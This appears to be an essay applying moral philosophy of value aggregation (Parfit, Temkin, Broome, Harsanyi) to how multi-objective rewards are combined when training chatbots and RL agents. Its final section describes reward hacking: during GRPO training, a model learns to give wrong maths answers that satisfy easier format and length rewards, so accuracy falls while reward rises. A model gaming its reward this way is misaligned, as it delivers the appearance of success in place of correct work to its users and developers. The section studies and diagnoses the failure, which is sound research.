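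Thomas Hurka has argued that a well-rounded life is better, other things being equal, than one devoted to a single good such as knowledge or achievement. On Hurka's view, the value of a little more knowledge, compared with a little more achievement, depends on how much of each a person already has. This dependence is compatible with adding, because concave sums have it too. Under the sum of square roots, someone with 9 units of knowledge and 1 of achievement gains about three times as much from a small step in achievement as from an equal step in knowledge, while someone with 4 of each gains the same from either. To rule out an additive account, we would need something more, such as a third good whose level changes how the first two compare.

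Hurka argues that a preference for well-roundedness need not favour dilettantes. Pursuing balance can mean achieving less overall, so for most people the best life still involves some specialisation. Suppose that dividing one's time evenly between two pursuits leads to achievements of (5,5), while concentrating on one leads to (9,4). The sum of square roots favours balance, but it is higher for the second life (5) than for the first (4.47).

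### The additive fallacy

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticises a common style of moral argument that assumes the contributions of separate factors add up. Brown illustrates it with James Rachels's discussion of euthanasia. Rachels imagines a man who drowns his cousin, and another who plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither act seems worse than the other. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die can't make one form of euthanasia worse than the other either. But this follows only if the difference contributes the same amount in both settings, and in an organic unity it might not.

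Developers can make the same mistake when they test an objective by changing one score. Suppose they care about the lower of the help and warmth scores. If help is 2, raising warmth from 5 to 8 changes nothing, and they might conclude that extra warmth is worthless. If help is 9, the same increase in warmth raises the result from 5 to 8. They can generalise from one test only if the value of extra warmth doesn't depend on the help score.

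### Equality and priority

The best-developed case for valuing balance in its own right comes from the debate about equality between people. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The parent can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish or to a city where the disabled child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though other considerations could outweigh this.

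Parfit separates two possible explanations. A telic egalitarian believes it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

Parfit's numbers measure benefits, not resources, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits someone as much as a rise from 99 to 100. The Priority View still gives more weight to the rise from 9 to 10. There are two reasons to use a concave rule. A tenth point of help may do the user less good than the first, or it may do just as much good but count for less. Only the second reason is like Parfit's view, because the first concerns how well the score measures benefit.

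Parfit separates the value of equality from its effects by imagining two populations that don't know of each other. In one possible world, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In another, everyone is at 140. Someone who prefers the equal world can't appeal to envy or social conflict. A telic egalitarian can say that inequality is bad in itself, but a prioritarian can also prefer the equal world by giving enough extra weight to the worse off. The geometric mean of 100 and 200 is about 141, so the unequal world ranks slightly higher by that measure. The harmonic mean is about 133, so the equal world ranks higher by that one, and this ranking can be produced by adding up terms that are each valued separately.

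Broome's *Lessons from economics* shows that economists had drawn Parfit's distinction earlier and more exactly. For Broome, a ranking values equality if it satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. A prioritarian ranking must also rank changes to any group's well-being without regard to the level of everyone else's. Broome calls this strong separability, and it is the independence condition applied to people instead of objectives. Prioritarianism also requires that any gain improves the result and that swapping people around makes no difference.

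We can apply Broome's test to three equally important objectives with positive scores on comparable scales.

| Rule | Favours every equalising transfer | Meets independence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No | Yes | Neither |
| Sum of square roots | Yes | Yes | Prioritarian |
| Other power means with finite p below 1 | Yes | Yes | Prioritarian |
| Smooth Chebyshev | Yes | Yes | Prioritarian |
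| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Prioritarian |
| Gap rule, or total × (1 − Gini) | Yes | No | Nonprioritarian |
| Minimum | No | No | Neither |

The gap rule may not treat inequality as bad, despite its place in the table. Buchak's *Relative Priority* defends a third view, on which people's good counts for more because they are worse off relative to others, though inequality is not bad in itself. The gap rule's rank weights fit this view well. The Choquet integral and the both-or-nothing reward fit Moore's organic unities more naturally, since they can make a combination worth more than its members are worth separately.

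### Levelling down

Telic egalitarianism holds that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's main objection, which he calls the Levelling Down Objection, is that this view implies a disaster would be an improvement in one respect if it made the better-off as badly off as everyone else, even though it helped nobody. The Priority View avoids this objection because it implies that a loss to the better-off is not an improvement in any respect when nobody gains.

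Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts a conclusion Parfit finds hard to believe, that a world where everyone is blind is fairer, and in that respect better, than a world where only half are, though much worse overall. In Temkin's view, it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Prioritarianism does not account for this unfairness. Temkin grants that people at 2,000 and 1,000 may be better off overall than people at 20 and 10, but considers the inequality worse in the first case.

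Temkin argues that the objection gets much of its force from the principle that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody, which he calls the Slogan. Choices that determine who will be born challenge this principle. One policy may lead to worse lives than another would have, but for different people, so nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Temkin also appeals to the idea that people should fare as they deserve, which may matter even when nobody benefits. He reports Ingmar Persson's argument that priority is an impersonal value too, because giving extra weight to a benefit when the recipient is badly off doesn't make the benefit any larger.

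A reward can penalise unevenness without favouring levelling down. Reducing a reply from (10,4) to (4,4) removes a gap of 6, but the gap rule's result still falls from 11 to 8. Parfit (2012) rejects a similar defence of egalitarianism, arguing that a moral theory must give plausible reasons as well as plausible verdicts. This objection matters less to a developer, because a model trained on one combined reward responds only to the total. But if the penalty were twice the gap, the same change would raise the result from 2 to 8, and training would favour the reply that is less helpful and no warmer.

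### Objectives are not people

Temkin's and Broome's reasons for valuing equality both depend on fairness, so they don't apply to training objectives. Giving a reply high marks for help and low marks for warmth isn't unfair to warmth. Broome explains equality through the fairness of satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and an objective has no claims. *Treating Broome Fairly* notes that satisfying several equally strong claims is no fairer than satisfying none of them. We need general goodness to explain why satisfying them all is better. Evenness among scores likewise can't explain why (10,10) is better than (0,0), since the two are equally even.

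These arguments do apply if the scores stand for people, as in Zhong and colleagues' work on groups with conflicting preferences. The groups may have a claim to fair treatment, and neglecting one may wrong its members.

The case for priority also weakens when all the scores concern one user. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argue that we should weigh gains and losses differently within one life than between people. Someone might reasonably accept a painful operation for a larger benefit later, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. Imposing the pain on one person to benefit another is much harder to justify. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, argue that egalitarian views respect this difference more fully than prioritarian ones.

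Trading some warmth for more help is usually more like a person having an operation for their own benefit than like sacrificing one person for another, because the same user receives both. Raising a low warmth score may still be urgent, but only because of what more warmth would do for the user. We can't justify that urgency by appealing to the claims of people who are badly off.

The difference between objectives and people also removes one of the best reasons for independence. Parfit doubts that it matters to someone if unknown people in a distant country are better off, which makes it natural to value each person's life separately. But a user gets help, warmth and brevity together in one message. Two sentences of sympathy might be welcome in a long reply but irritating in a very short one, where they leave little room for advice. In this respect, objectives are more like Brown's football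 team than Parfit's two unconnected populations.

The levelling-down objection still has some force, because cutting help from 10 to 4 without adding any warmth seems to make the user worse off. A weaker plan might be kinder if a brilliant one makes a slightly cool tone feel colder, but then the warmth score should have gone up when the plan got worse. The developers scored warmth without regard to the rest of the message, and they can correct that without treating evenness as good in itself.

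### Counting balance as another objective

Broome used a similar correction to defend separability between people in *Weighing Goods* (1991), alongside a formal argument based on choices under uncertainty. If inequality is bad because it is unfair, and unfairness harms the person who gets less than their share, then that harm belongs in the measure of that person's good. Each person's good then already reflects the comparison with others, so we can add up everyone's good without a separate term for inequality. Temkin replies that unfairness can make an outcome worse without being worse for anyone, in which case nobody's good should include it.

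If someone values balance, a more direct way to keep adding is to count balance as one of the features being added. This fits the view, which Schwarz defends in *Is value additive?*, that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features. For the three objectives of help, warmth and brevity, let the balance score be minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap rule then becomes a weighted sum of four scores, with weights of 1 for each objective and 0.5 for balance.

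This weighted sum ranks (5,5,5) above (4,7,5) but (4,7,10) above (5,5,10), which no additive rule could do with the original three scores. The contradiction disappears because raising brevity from 5 to 10 now also lowers balance, by 5 when (5,5,5) becomes (5,5,10) but by only 3 when (4,7,5) becomes (4,7,10). We can't restore the test by holding balance fixed, since no reply can score (5,5,5) and have a gap of 3.

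The same trick turns any rule that assigns a number to each reply into a weighted sum. We can give the original objectives zero weight and add one objective equal to the rule's result. For the minimum, the added objective is the lowest score. For the both-or-nothing reward, it is whether the reply passes both tests. Even a rule that prefers (5,5,5) to (5,5,10) can be rewritten like this. The trick fails for leximin with continuous scores only because no single number can reproduce its ranking.

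Brown proves a related result about propositions. Suppose that there are only three possible replies, which the lower-score rule values at 0 for the cold plan, 0 for the empty sympathy and 5 for the balanced reply at (5,5). We can assign values to three less specific facts:

- The reply is not the cold plan: 2.5.
- The reply is not the empty sympathy: 2.5.
- The reply is not the balanced one: −2.5.

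Two of these facts are true of each reply. The balanced reply gets 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and each of the others gets 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. Brown gives a formula that finds such values for any finite number of possibilities, however we value the complete possibilities. Additivity in this sense therefore doesn't constrain how we value them.

These sums are hard to accept as explanations of a reply's value. Nobody values a reply because it isn't the cold plan or the empty sympathy, and we found the values of those facts by working backwards from the values of the replies. Brown acknowledges this objection and distinguishes the claim that values add up from the stronger claim that the parts explain the value of the whole. The proof supports only the first claim, and Brown considers the second implausible for propositions.

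### What a fixed list can tell us

One way to give additivity more content is to restrict which features we may add. Brown discusses a proposal by Graham Oddie, based on Kant's view that happiness is good for a virtuous person to have but bad for a vicious one. Suppose that the four combinations have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| **Virtuous** | 6 | 4 |
| **Vicious** | 0 | 2 |

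Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so the four values can't be sums of a fixed value for virtue and a fixed value for happiness. Oddie replaces happiness with getting what one deserves, as a happy virtuous person and an unhappy vicious one both do. If virtue is worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, the sums match all four.

Oddie requires the features to be independent, so that any option for one can occur with any option for another. Virtue and desert meet this requirement, but adding the gap score to the original three scores violates it, because those scores already determine the gap.

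The requirement also rules out some all-or-nothing values. Suppose that being both virtuous and happy is good, while the other three combinations are equally worthless. If two independent yes-or-no features explained these values, having both features would be better than the other three combinations, which would tie. But in a sum, a feature that adds nothing when the other is absent also adds nothing when the other is present, so no choice of two such features can reproduce these values.

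Brown considers Oddie's restriction arbitrary. For example, if exactly five possibilities differ in value-relevant ways, two independent features can't describe them, because five isn't the product of two whole numbers above 1. The restriction also permits some gap rules. If help and warmth could take any value, positive or negative, we could replace them with their total and their signed difference. These are independent, and the total minus half the size of the difference is additive in them. If scores are limited to 0 to 10, the total and difference are no longer independent, because a total of 20 requires a difference of zero.

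Similar questions arise about the order of events in a life. Many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain equally good moments. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, James L. D. Brown examines Dale Dorsey's argument that this order can matter even if momentary well-being fully determines how good a life is. Brown argues that combining these views requires stronger commitments than Dorsey recognises. Appealing to the shape of a life, or to balance, doesn't settle whether the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts until we say what counts as a part and what determines its value.

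For a chatbot, the claim that value is additive in some list of objectives has almost no content, since we can put the desired ranking into the list. It is more useful to claim that value is additive in help, warmth and brevity as the developers have already scored them. This rules out the gap rule, and the developers can test it by asking people to compare replies.

Balance could still be a fourth objective in its own right if the developers measured it separately. They might ask readers to rate how well a reply's advice and tone fit together. If replies with the same help, warmth and brevity scores got different ratings, the ratings would contain information that those three scores lack. A gap calculated from the three scores adds no information, although including it in the reward can still change which replies the reward favours.

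## Balance on average or in every single outcome

Suppose one chatbot tosses a coin before each reply and sends either the cold plan, at (10,0), or the empty sympathy, at (0,10). Another always sends the weaker balanced reply, at (4,4). Under a rule that favours balance, either chatbot can do better, depending on whether we average the scores before or after applying the rule.

We could average each objective over the replies and then apply the rule, which the literature calls scalarised expected return. The coin-tossing chatbot averages (5,5), so the sum of square roots gives it 4.47, against 4 for the chatbot that always sends (4,4). Or we could apply the rule to each reply and then average the results, which is called expected scalarised return. Both of the coin-tossing chatbot's replies score 3.16, so its average is also 3.16, lower than the 4 for the chatbot that always sends (4,4).

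A weighted sum gives the same result either way, because

w₁ · average(s₁) + w₂ · average(s₂) = average(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂).

With both weights equal to 1, the coin-tosser gets 10 and the other chatbot gets 8, whether we average across replies before or after adding the scores. A developer who uses a weighted sum therefore never has to decide whether they want balance on average or in each reply, but one who uses a curved rule does.

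When a concave rule combines several objectives into one score, the average score across outcomes is never higher than the score of the average outcome. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) chose to maximise the average score, so that a policy couldn't count as fair by being unfair in a different direction each time. In their example, one policy gives two users (1,0) or (0,1) with equal chances, and another always gives both users slightly less than a half. The first policy's geometric mean is 0 in every run, but it is higher than the second's if we average each user's reward across runs before taking the geometric mean.

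In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues recommend averaging first when a policy's value comes from many runs together, and applying the rule first when a single run has to be good, as with a medical treatment. A chatbot sends millions of replies, but each user sees only a few, so applying the rule first usually seems the better fit. The developer still has to decide what counts as one outcome. A daily user might be happy with a practical reply on Monday and a kind one on Tuesday, and then scoring the whole week would make more sense than scoring each reply.

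### Successes that need to coincide

Suppose each reply either passes or fails on each objective, scoring 1 or 0. One chatbot passes both half the time and fails both the other half. Another always passes exactly one, with even odds of which. Under an additive rule with transformations f and g, their averages are

½[f(1) + g(1)] + ½[f(0) + g(0)]

½[f(1) + g(0)] + ½[f(0) + g(1)].

Both lines contain the same four terms, so the chatbots tie whatever f and g are. The average score under an additive rule depends only on each objective's own pass rate, and both chatbots pass each objective half the time.

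Anyone who prefers one of the two chatbots to the other has a preference that no additive rule can express. Suppose the objectives are that a program runs and that it solves the right problem. A program is useful only if it does both, so a coding assistant whose programs do both half the time and neither the other half is useful half the time, while one whose programs always do exactly one is never useful. The both-or-nothing reward averages ½ for the first assistant and 0 for the second.

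Counting the passes gives both assistants an average of 1. So although counting comes close to the both-or-nothing rule for single replies, it doesn't reflect whether the successes occur in the same reply. By the same test, additive rules also fail for someone with the opposite preference, who would rather be sure of one success than risk having none.

### Where the product and the logarithms part

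The product of the scores and the sum of their logarithms rank single replies the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. For example, an even chance of (9,9) or (1,1) has a higher expected product than a certain (4,4), 41 compared with 16, but a lower expected sum of logarithms, log 9 compared with log 16.

| Rule | (9,9) | (1,1) | Average for the gamble | Sure (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
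| Product | 81 | 1 | 41 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of logarithms | 4.39 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.77 |

The gamble scores higher under the product and the geometric mean, while the sure reply scores higher under the logarithms. All three replies are perfectly balanced, so the difference in ranking comes from risk. Logarithms shrink large results more than small ones, so the chance of (9,9) does less to offset the risk of (1,1).

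The product also passes the test for valuing joint success. With scores of 4 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, the product averages 8.5 for an even chance of (4,4) or (1,1), and 4 for an even chance of (4,1) or (1,4). The sum of logarithms averages 1.39 for both gambles.

The same thing happens with the power means. With pass-or-fail scores, the power mean with p = ½ gives (1,1) a score of 1 and (1,0) only 0.25, so the chatbot whose successes coincide averages 0.5 and the other averages 0.25. The sum of square roots ranks single replies the same way but gives both chatbots an average of 1. The two rules are therefore not interchangeable for a developer who trains on the average reward, only for one who uses the aggregate of the averages, where each rule produces one number per policy.

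### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences about gambles must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to the objectives of an AI system. It makes these assumptions:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The member ranks all gambles consistently and without sudden jumps. Also, if they prefer A to B, they prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other odds. (Decision theorists call this last axiom independence, but it concerns chances, unlike the independence condition for objectives.)
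- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. This is Pareto indifference.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The axioms guarantee that we can give each outcome a utility, so that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the group's utility is

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

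where V₁ to Vₙ are the members' utilities and c and the weights are constants. The weights could be negative, unless we also assume that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

The reason is fairly simple. By Pareto indifference, two gambles that give every member the same expected utility are equally good for the group. The group's utility is therefore some function W of the list of members' expected utilities. If we toss a coin between two gambles with lists v and v′, each member's expected utility is the average of the two, and so is the group's. This means that

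W(½v + ½v′) = ½W(v) + ½W(v′).

The same holds for any other odds, so W can't curve, and the only functions without curvature are weighted sums plus a constant.

When the members are objectives, the theorem adds up utilities, which can differ from the raw scores. Suppose a developer, thinking only about warmth, finds a sure score of 2.5 exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 0, and judges other gambles in the same way. Their utility for warmth is then the square root of its score. If they judge help similarly, Harsanyi's weighted sum is a weighted sum of square roots, which favours balance. The strength of that preference comes entirely from how cautious they are about each objective separately. Pitis points out that applying another curve to these utilities would mean they were no longer von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

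A developer who wants successes to coincide has to reject Pareto indifference, the assumption that a group should be indifferent between two gambles if all its members are. Each objective has the same odds in both gambles, so the assumption would make the developer indifferent too. The assumption is attractive for groups of people because no member has a reason to complain if the group treats the two gambles as equal. When the objectives are help and warmth, a user who needs both in the same reply does have a reason to complain.

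### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967 on grounds of fairness. In a version of his example, a single dose of medicine would help Ann and Bob equally. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of (1,0), and giving it to Bob produces (0,1). With equal weights, these outcomes are equally good, and so is tossing a coin to decide who gets the dose, since the expected total is also 1. Diamond thought the coin toss was better than giving the dose to Ann outright because it gives Bob a fair chance. That preference violates the axiom about chances, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

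Some defenders of the theorem answer that we should describe the outcomes more fully. If Ann gets the medicine through favouritism, Bob suffers an unfairness that he wouldn't suffer if she won a fair toss. Broome's approach fits this answer because it counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. The coin toss can then have a higher expected total without any change to the theorem. The worry is that if we may redescribe outcomes freely, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

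Another reply is that Diamond's preference leads to endless coin tosses. If the coin selects Ann, tossing again looks better than giving her the medicine, just as tossing did at the start. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that this doesn't follow. A parent who has tossed a coin to decide which child gets a treat can reasonably refuse to toss it again, because the other child has already had a chance. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal accepted Diamond's objection in 1992 and proposed a curved function of people's expected utilities, under which randomising can be better than either certain outcome.

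The aggregate of the averages applies a curved rule to averages, and it ranks the coin-tossing chatbot above both of its replies in the same way. But the fairness argument works only for people, not for help and warmth. A user who has received the cold plan gains nothing from knowing that the coin might have produced sympathy.

### Is one reward enough?

So far, each outcome has been a single reply, but in reinforcement learning a system often takes many steps and gets a reward at each one. Training tries to maximise the average total. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that maximising this total could explain intelligence in general. They meant a scalar reward, which is a single number, and argued that it could cover several objectives because it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They saw multi-objective methods as solutions for special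 cases. Richard Sutton, a co-author, had told critics in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum may be unable to select the best compromise, and that a single number cannot represent some rankings, such as those that give one objective absolute priority. They also reversed the argument about special cases, arguing that a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry, so a method that handles lists is more general. A system that receives only the combined number also cannot adapt quickly if people change their priorities, because it never learns how its actions affect each objective.

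A curved rule would avoid the limits of weighted sums, but a later essay, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, describes the drawbacks of building one into a scalar reward. Suppose the system should do as well as possible on one objective while keeping another above a threshold. The second score might pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the system gets no reward until the task ends, which slows learning. The system also needs to know its scores so far, and it can pursue only the average of the combined scores from each attempt.

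In a comment on the essay *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned how much having several objectives differs from having one. He asked whether a system that combines a list of values, V, using a function, S, could be said to have a single, more complicated objective, S(V). Byrnes saw two benefits that a single objective couldn't provide. People can inspect the separate values in V, and they can change S while the system is running. He thinks the brain does something similar when hunger increases the appeal of a plan to eat and nausea reduces it.

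Smith and colleagues replied that their agents combine the objectives when choosing an action, not when receiving a reward, and that whether to call this multi-objective is a matter of semantics. With a curved rule, though, the timing can change what the agent does. The values in V estimate average future results, so applying S to them transforms the results after averaging, while applying S to each reward transforms them before. In the same discussion, Smith and colleagues say that transforming the rewards makes an agent more averse to risk, since a good step can't cancel out a bad one before the penalty applies, but also makes it learn more slowly.

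Byrnes's suggestion works for the average of the aggregates, because the reward for a finished outcome can be S applied to its scores. It fails for the aggregate of the averages. Under the sum of square roots, the cold plan and the empty sympathy each get 3.16, and the coin toss between them gets 4.47. However complex it is, a reward attached to the replies gives the coin toss the average of what the two replies get, so it can't place the coin toss above both.

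### Rewards without memory

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A reward gets its meaning from the policies it ranks above others, so we can ask which rankings a given kind of reward can produce. Most of the research concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rankings based on a policy's average total for each objective. They proved that if any Markov reward produces such a ranking, a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards also produces it. So no Markov reward can rank policies by their lowest average or by how many thresholds they meet, except in trivial cases, such as when the same objective is always the lowest.

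They explain the result by noting that some of these rankings may require a policy with memory, while a Markov reward never does. If each step earns one point on either of two objectives, they suggest, the best choice may depend on which objective has earned more so far. That explanation fits the average of the aggregates better than the rankings in their theorem, because Lu and colleagues showed that a policy that randomises afresh in each situation can reach any achievable average without memory. Here, it could toss a coin at every step. The theorem is sound, but the coin-tossing chatbot is a simpler example of it, because its lowest average is higher than that of either reply alone.

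The theorem is about ranking every policy correctly, which is much more demanding than ranking the right policy first. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes an easy way to rank the right policy first if that policy always makes the same choice in the same state. The reward is +1 when the system does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But the developer would have to know the best policy before training. Skalse and Abate focus on whole rankings because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect ones correctly.

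They also proved that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of steps in the same way, then one reward's total is always the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. (The proof requires each step's reward to count at least half as much as the previous step's.) A developer therefore can't generally get the square root of total warmth by choosing a reward for each step.

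The restriction doesn't apply when only one path leads to each state. The state then records everything that has happened, so the developer can transform the total freely. Skalse and Abate consider this exception of limited use because the designer would need to know the environment in detail. But it covers a language model writing a reply, since the model's state is the text so far. The theorems therefore don't rule out scoring the finished text with the minimum, the product or any other rule. The restriction is a bigger problem for robots and games, where different histories can lead to the same state.

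Markov rewards fall short for much the same reason as additive rules, except that the terms are now steps instead of objectives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether one exists. For example, suppose a system sends two messages and should make both formal or both casual, but its state doesn't record the tone of the first. Together, the two consistent policies have the same total reward as the two inconsistent ones, because each pair contains the same four rewards. So the consistent policies can't both rank above the inconsistent ones.

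*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more, temporal indifference. This axiom requires that adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step.

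Applying the sum of square roots to totals breaks this rule. Suppose a system can earn either (5,0) or (1,1) next. If it has earned nothing yet, (5,0) is better, by 2.24 to 2. If it has already earned (10,0), the final totals would be (15,0) or (11,1), and (1,1) is better, by 4.32 to 3.87. The sum is additive across objectives, but the best next choice still depends on what the system has already earned.

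Bowling and colleagues show that when preferences satisfy the other axioms but not temporal indifference, a reward that depends on history can always express them. At each step, the system receives the change in the utility of its history. With square roots, raising total warmth from 1 to 4 gives a reward of √4 − √1 = 1, while raising it from 6 to 9 gives only √9 − √6 = 0.55. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Even a reward that depends on history can't express the aggregate of the averages, though, because that aggregate violates the axiom about chances.

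### When the future counts differently

Even a weighted sum can need memory if some objectives discount the future more than others. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. But each later day of play counts half as much as the one before, while each later day of work counts nine tenths as much. The plans then have these values:

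| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan will be to play for one more day. This repeats until the person has played every day, which is the worst plan.

Pitis proved that no Markov reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount rates while satisfying the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem and keeping plans consistent over time. The problem disappears if the discount rates are all the same. Otherwise, it can be solved by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 0.25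 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person keeps to the plan. The system has to store only one extra number for each objective.

### Keeping a running total

Under a curved rule for combining scores, the best action can depend on what the agent has already done. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with time for three steps. It can complete three rides in A, drive to B and complete two rides there, or complete one ride in each, for scores of (3,0), (0,2) and (1,1). The geometric mean ranks (1,1) highest, but no weighted sum does. To achieve (1,1), the taxi must pick up a passenger the first time it is free in A and drive to B the next time, so it can't choose its action from its location alone.

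The best choice also depends on what the system has already earned. Suppose the rule is to maximize the product of the two totals, and the system can earn either (1,1) or (10,0) from now on. Taken alone, (1,1) has the higher product, 1 rather than 0. But if the system has already earned (0,10), adding (1,1) gives (1,11), with a product of 11, while adding (10,0) gives (10,10), with a product of 100.

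A system can do much worse if it forgets the past. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users is chosen at random to receive one point. The system then gives a point to everyone except one user of its choice. If it remembers who received the first point, it can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with one point. Without memory, it guesses right only one time in n, and otherwise someone gets nothing. The expected geometric mean is 1 with memory and 1/n without it.

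Peng and colleagues proved that the system doesn't need to remember every step, only the current state, the total earned so far on each objective and the time left. At each step, it chooses the action with the best expected final result, counting what it has already earned. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues found that adding a running total to the state works for many other goals too, including keeping several quantities near their targets. They also trained one agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong by changing the total it started with.

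### What this costs to compute

Finding the best policy for the average of the aggregates can still be very hard. Fan and colleagues proved this for the geometric mean, using a system that hands out items one at a time. Each item may be worth different amounts to different people, and the goal is to maximise the geometric mean of their totals. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division in every case. This holds even when nothing in the environment is random. The aggregate of the averages is easier to optimise, since efficient methods can find a randomised policy that maximises the geometric mean of average rewards.

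Peng and colleagues' algorithm rounds the running totals to a grid and works backwards from the end of the task. For rules that are smooth enough, it can get as close to the best policy as we like if the grid is fine enough. Its running time grows with the square of the number of states, but exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and totals rounded to whole points, two objectives have about 10,000 possible combinations of totals, and five have about 10 billion.

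They tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi serving several queues of passengers. With two queues, it achieved a geometric mean of 7.6, compared with 6.4 for the best alternative. With five, it achieved 2.3, compared with 1.2. A weighted sum scored 0 in both cases, which means it left at least one queue without any rides. But when the goal was to maximise the lower of two scores, a simple policy that alternated between serving each queue for a fixed time did better than the algorithm, scoring 4.1 to its 3.0.

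Methods that need less computation have fewer guarantees. Fan and colleagues' version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future value of each action, keeps a separate estimate for each objective. It adds these estimates to the running totals and applies the rule to the sums. The estimates settle as training continues, but the resulting policy may not be the best one, because the method averages over possible futures before applying the rule.

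To avoid that, Chouaki and colleagues train a network to predict how likely each combination of future scores is. They can then apply the rule to every combination before averaging, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objectives. With 50 levels per objective, the network has to handle 2,500 combinations for two objectives and more than six million for four.

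## How summed rewards drift towards the easy objective in language-model training

A weighted sum of rewards can score the right response highest and still train a model to give a wrong one. Suppose a model learns to solve maths problems from three scores, each 0 or 1, for accuracy, format and length. A response that passes on all three gets the highest total, 3. But a wrong answer that passes on format and length already gets 2, and the model can learn to produce one much more easily.

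Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training can get stuck on the easy objective. In the first stage, which they call profile aliasing, different score vectors get the same total. For example, a correct answer that is untidy and too long scores (1,0,0), while a wrong answer that is tidy and too long scores (0,1,0). Both total 1, so GRPO treats them alike.

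The second stage is shortcut lock-in. Format and length improve first because a model can satisfy them even on problems it can't solve. Responses scoring (0,1,1), which are wrong but meet the format and length objectives, then displace the rest. Since GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, a prompt whose responses all score (0,1,1) provides no training signal for finding the right answer.

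Good responses become too rare to learn from, which is a bigger problem than aliasing (different score vectors getting the same reward). Aliasing alone doesn't explain much, since weights of 4, 2 and 1 would give all eight possible score vectors different totals, while the lowest-score rule gives seven of the eight a reward of 0.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Yuan and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 maths problems, using GRPO with eight responses per problem. The length score was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell steadily to 0 at the limit of 3,000.

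In a run with equal weights, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The total would have fallen only if accuracy had more than four times the weight of each of the other two rewards.

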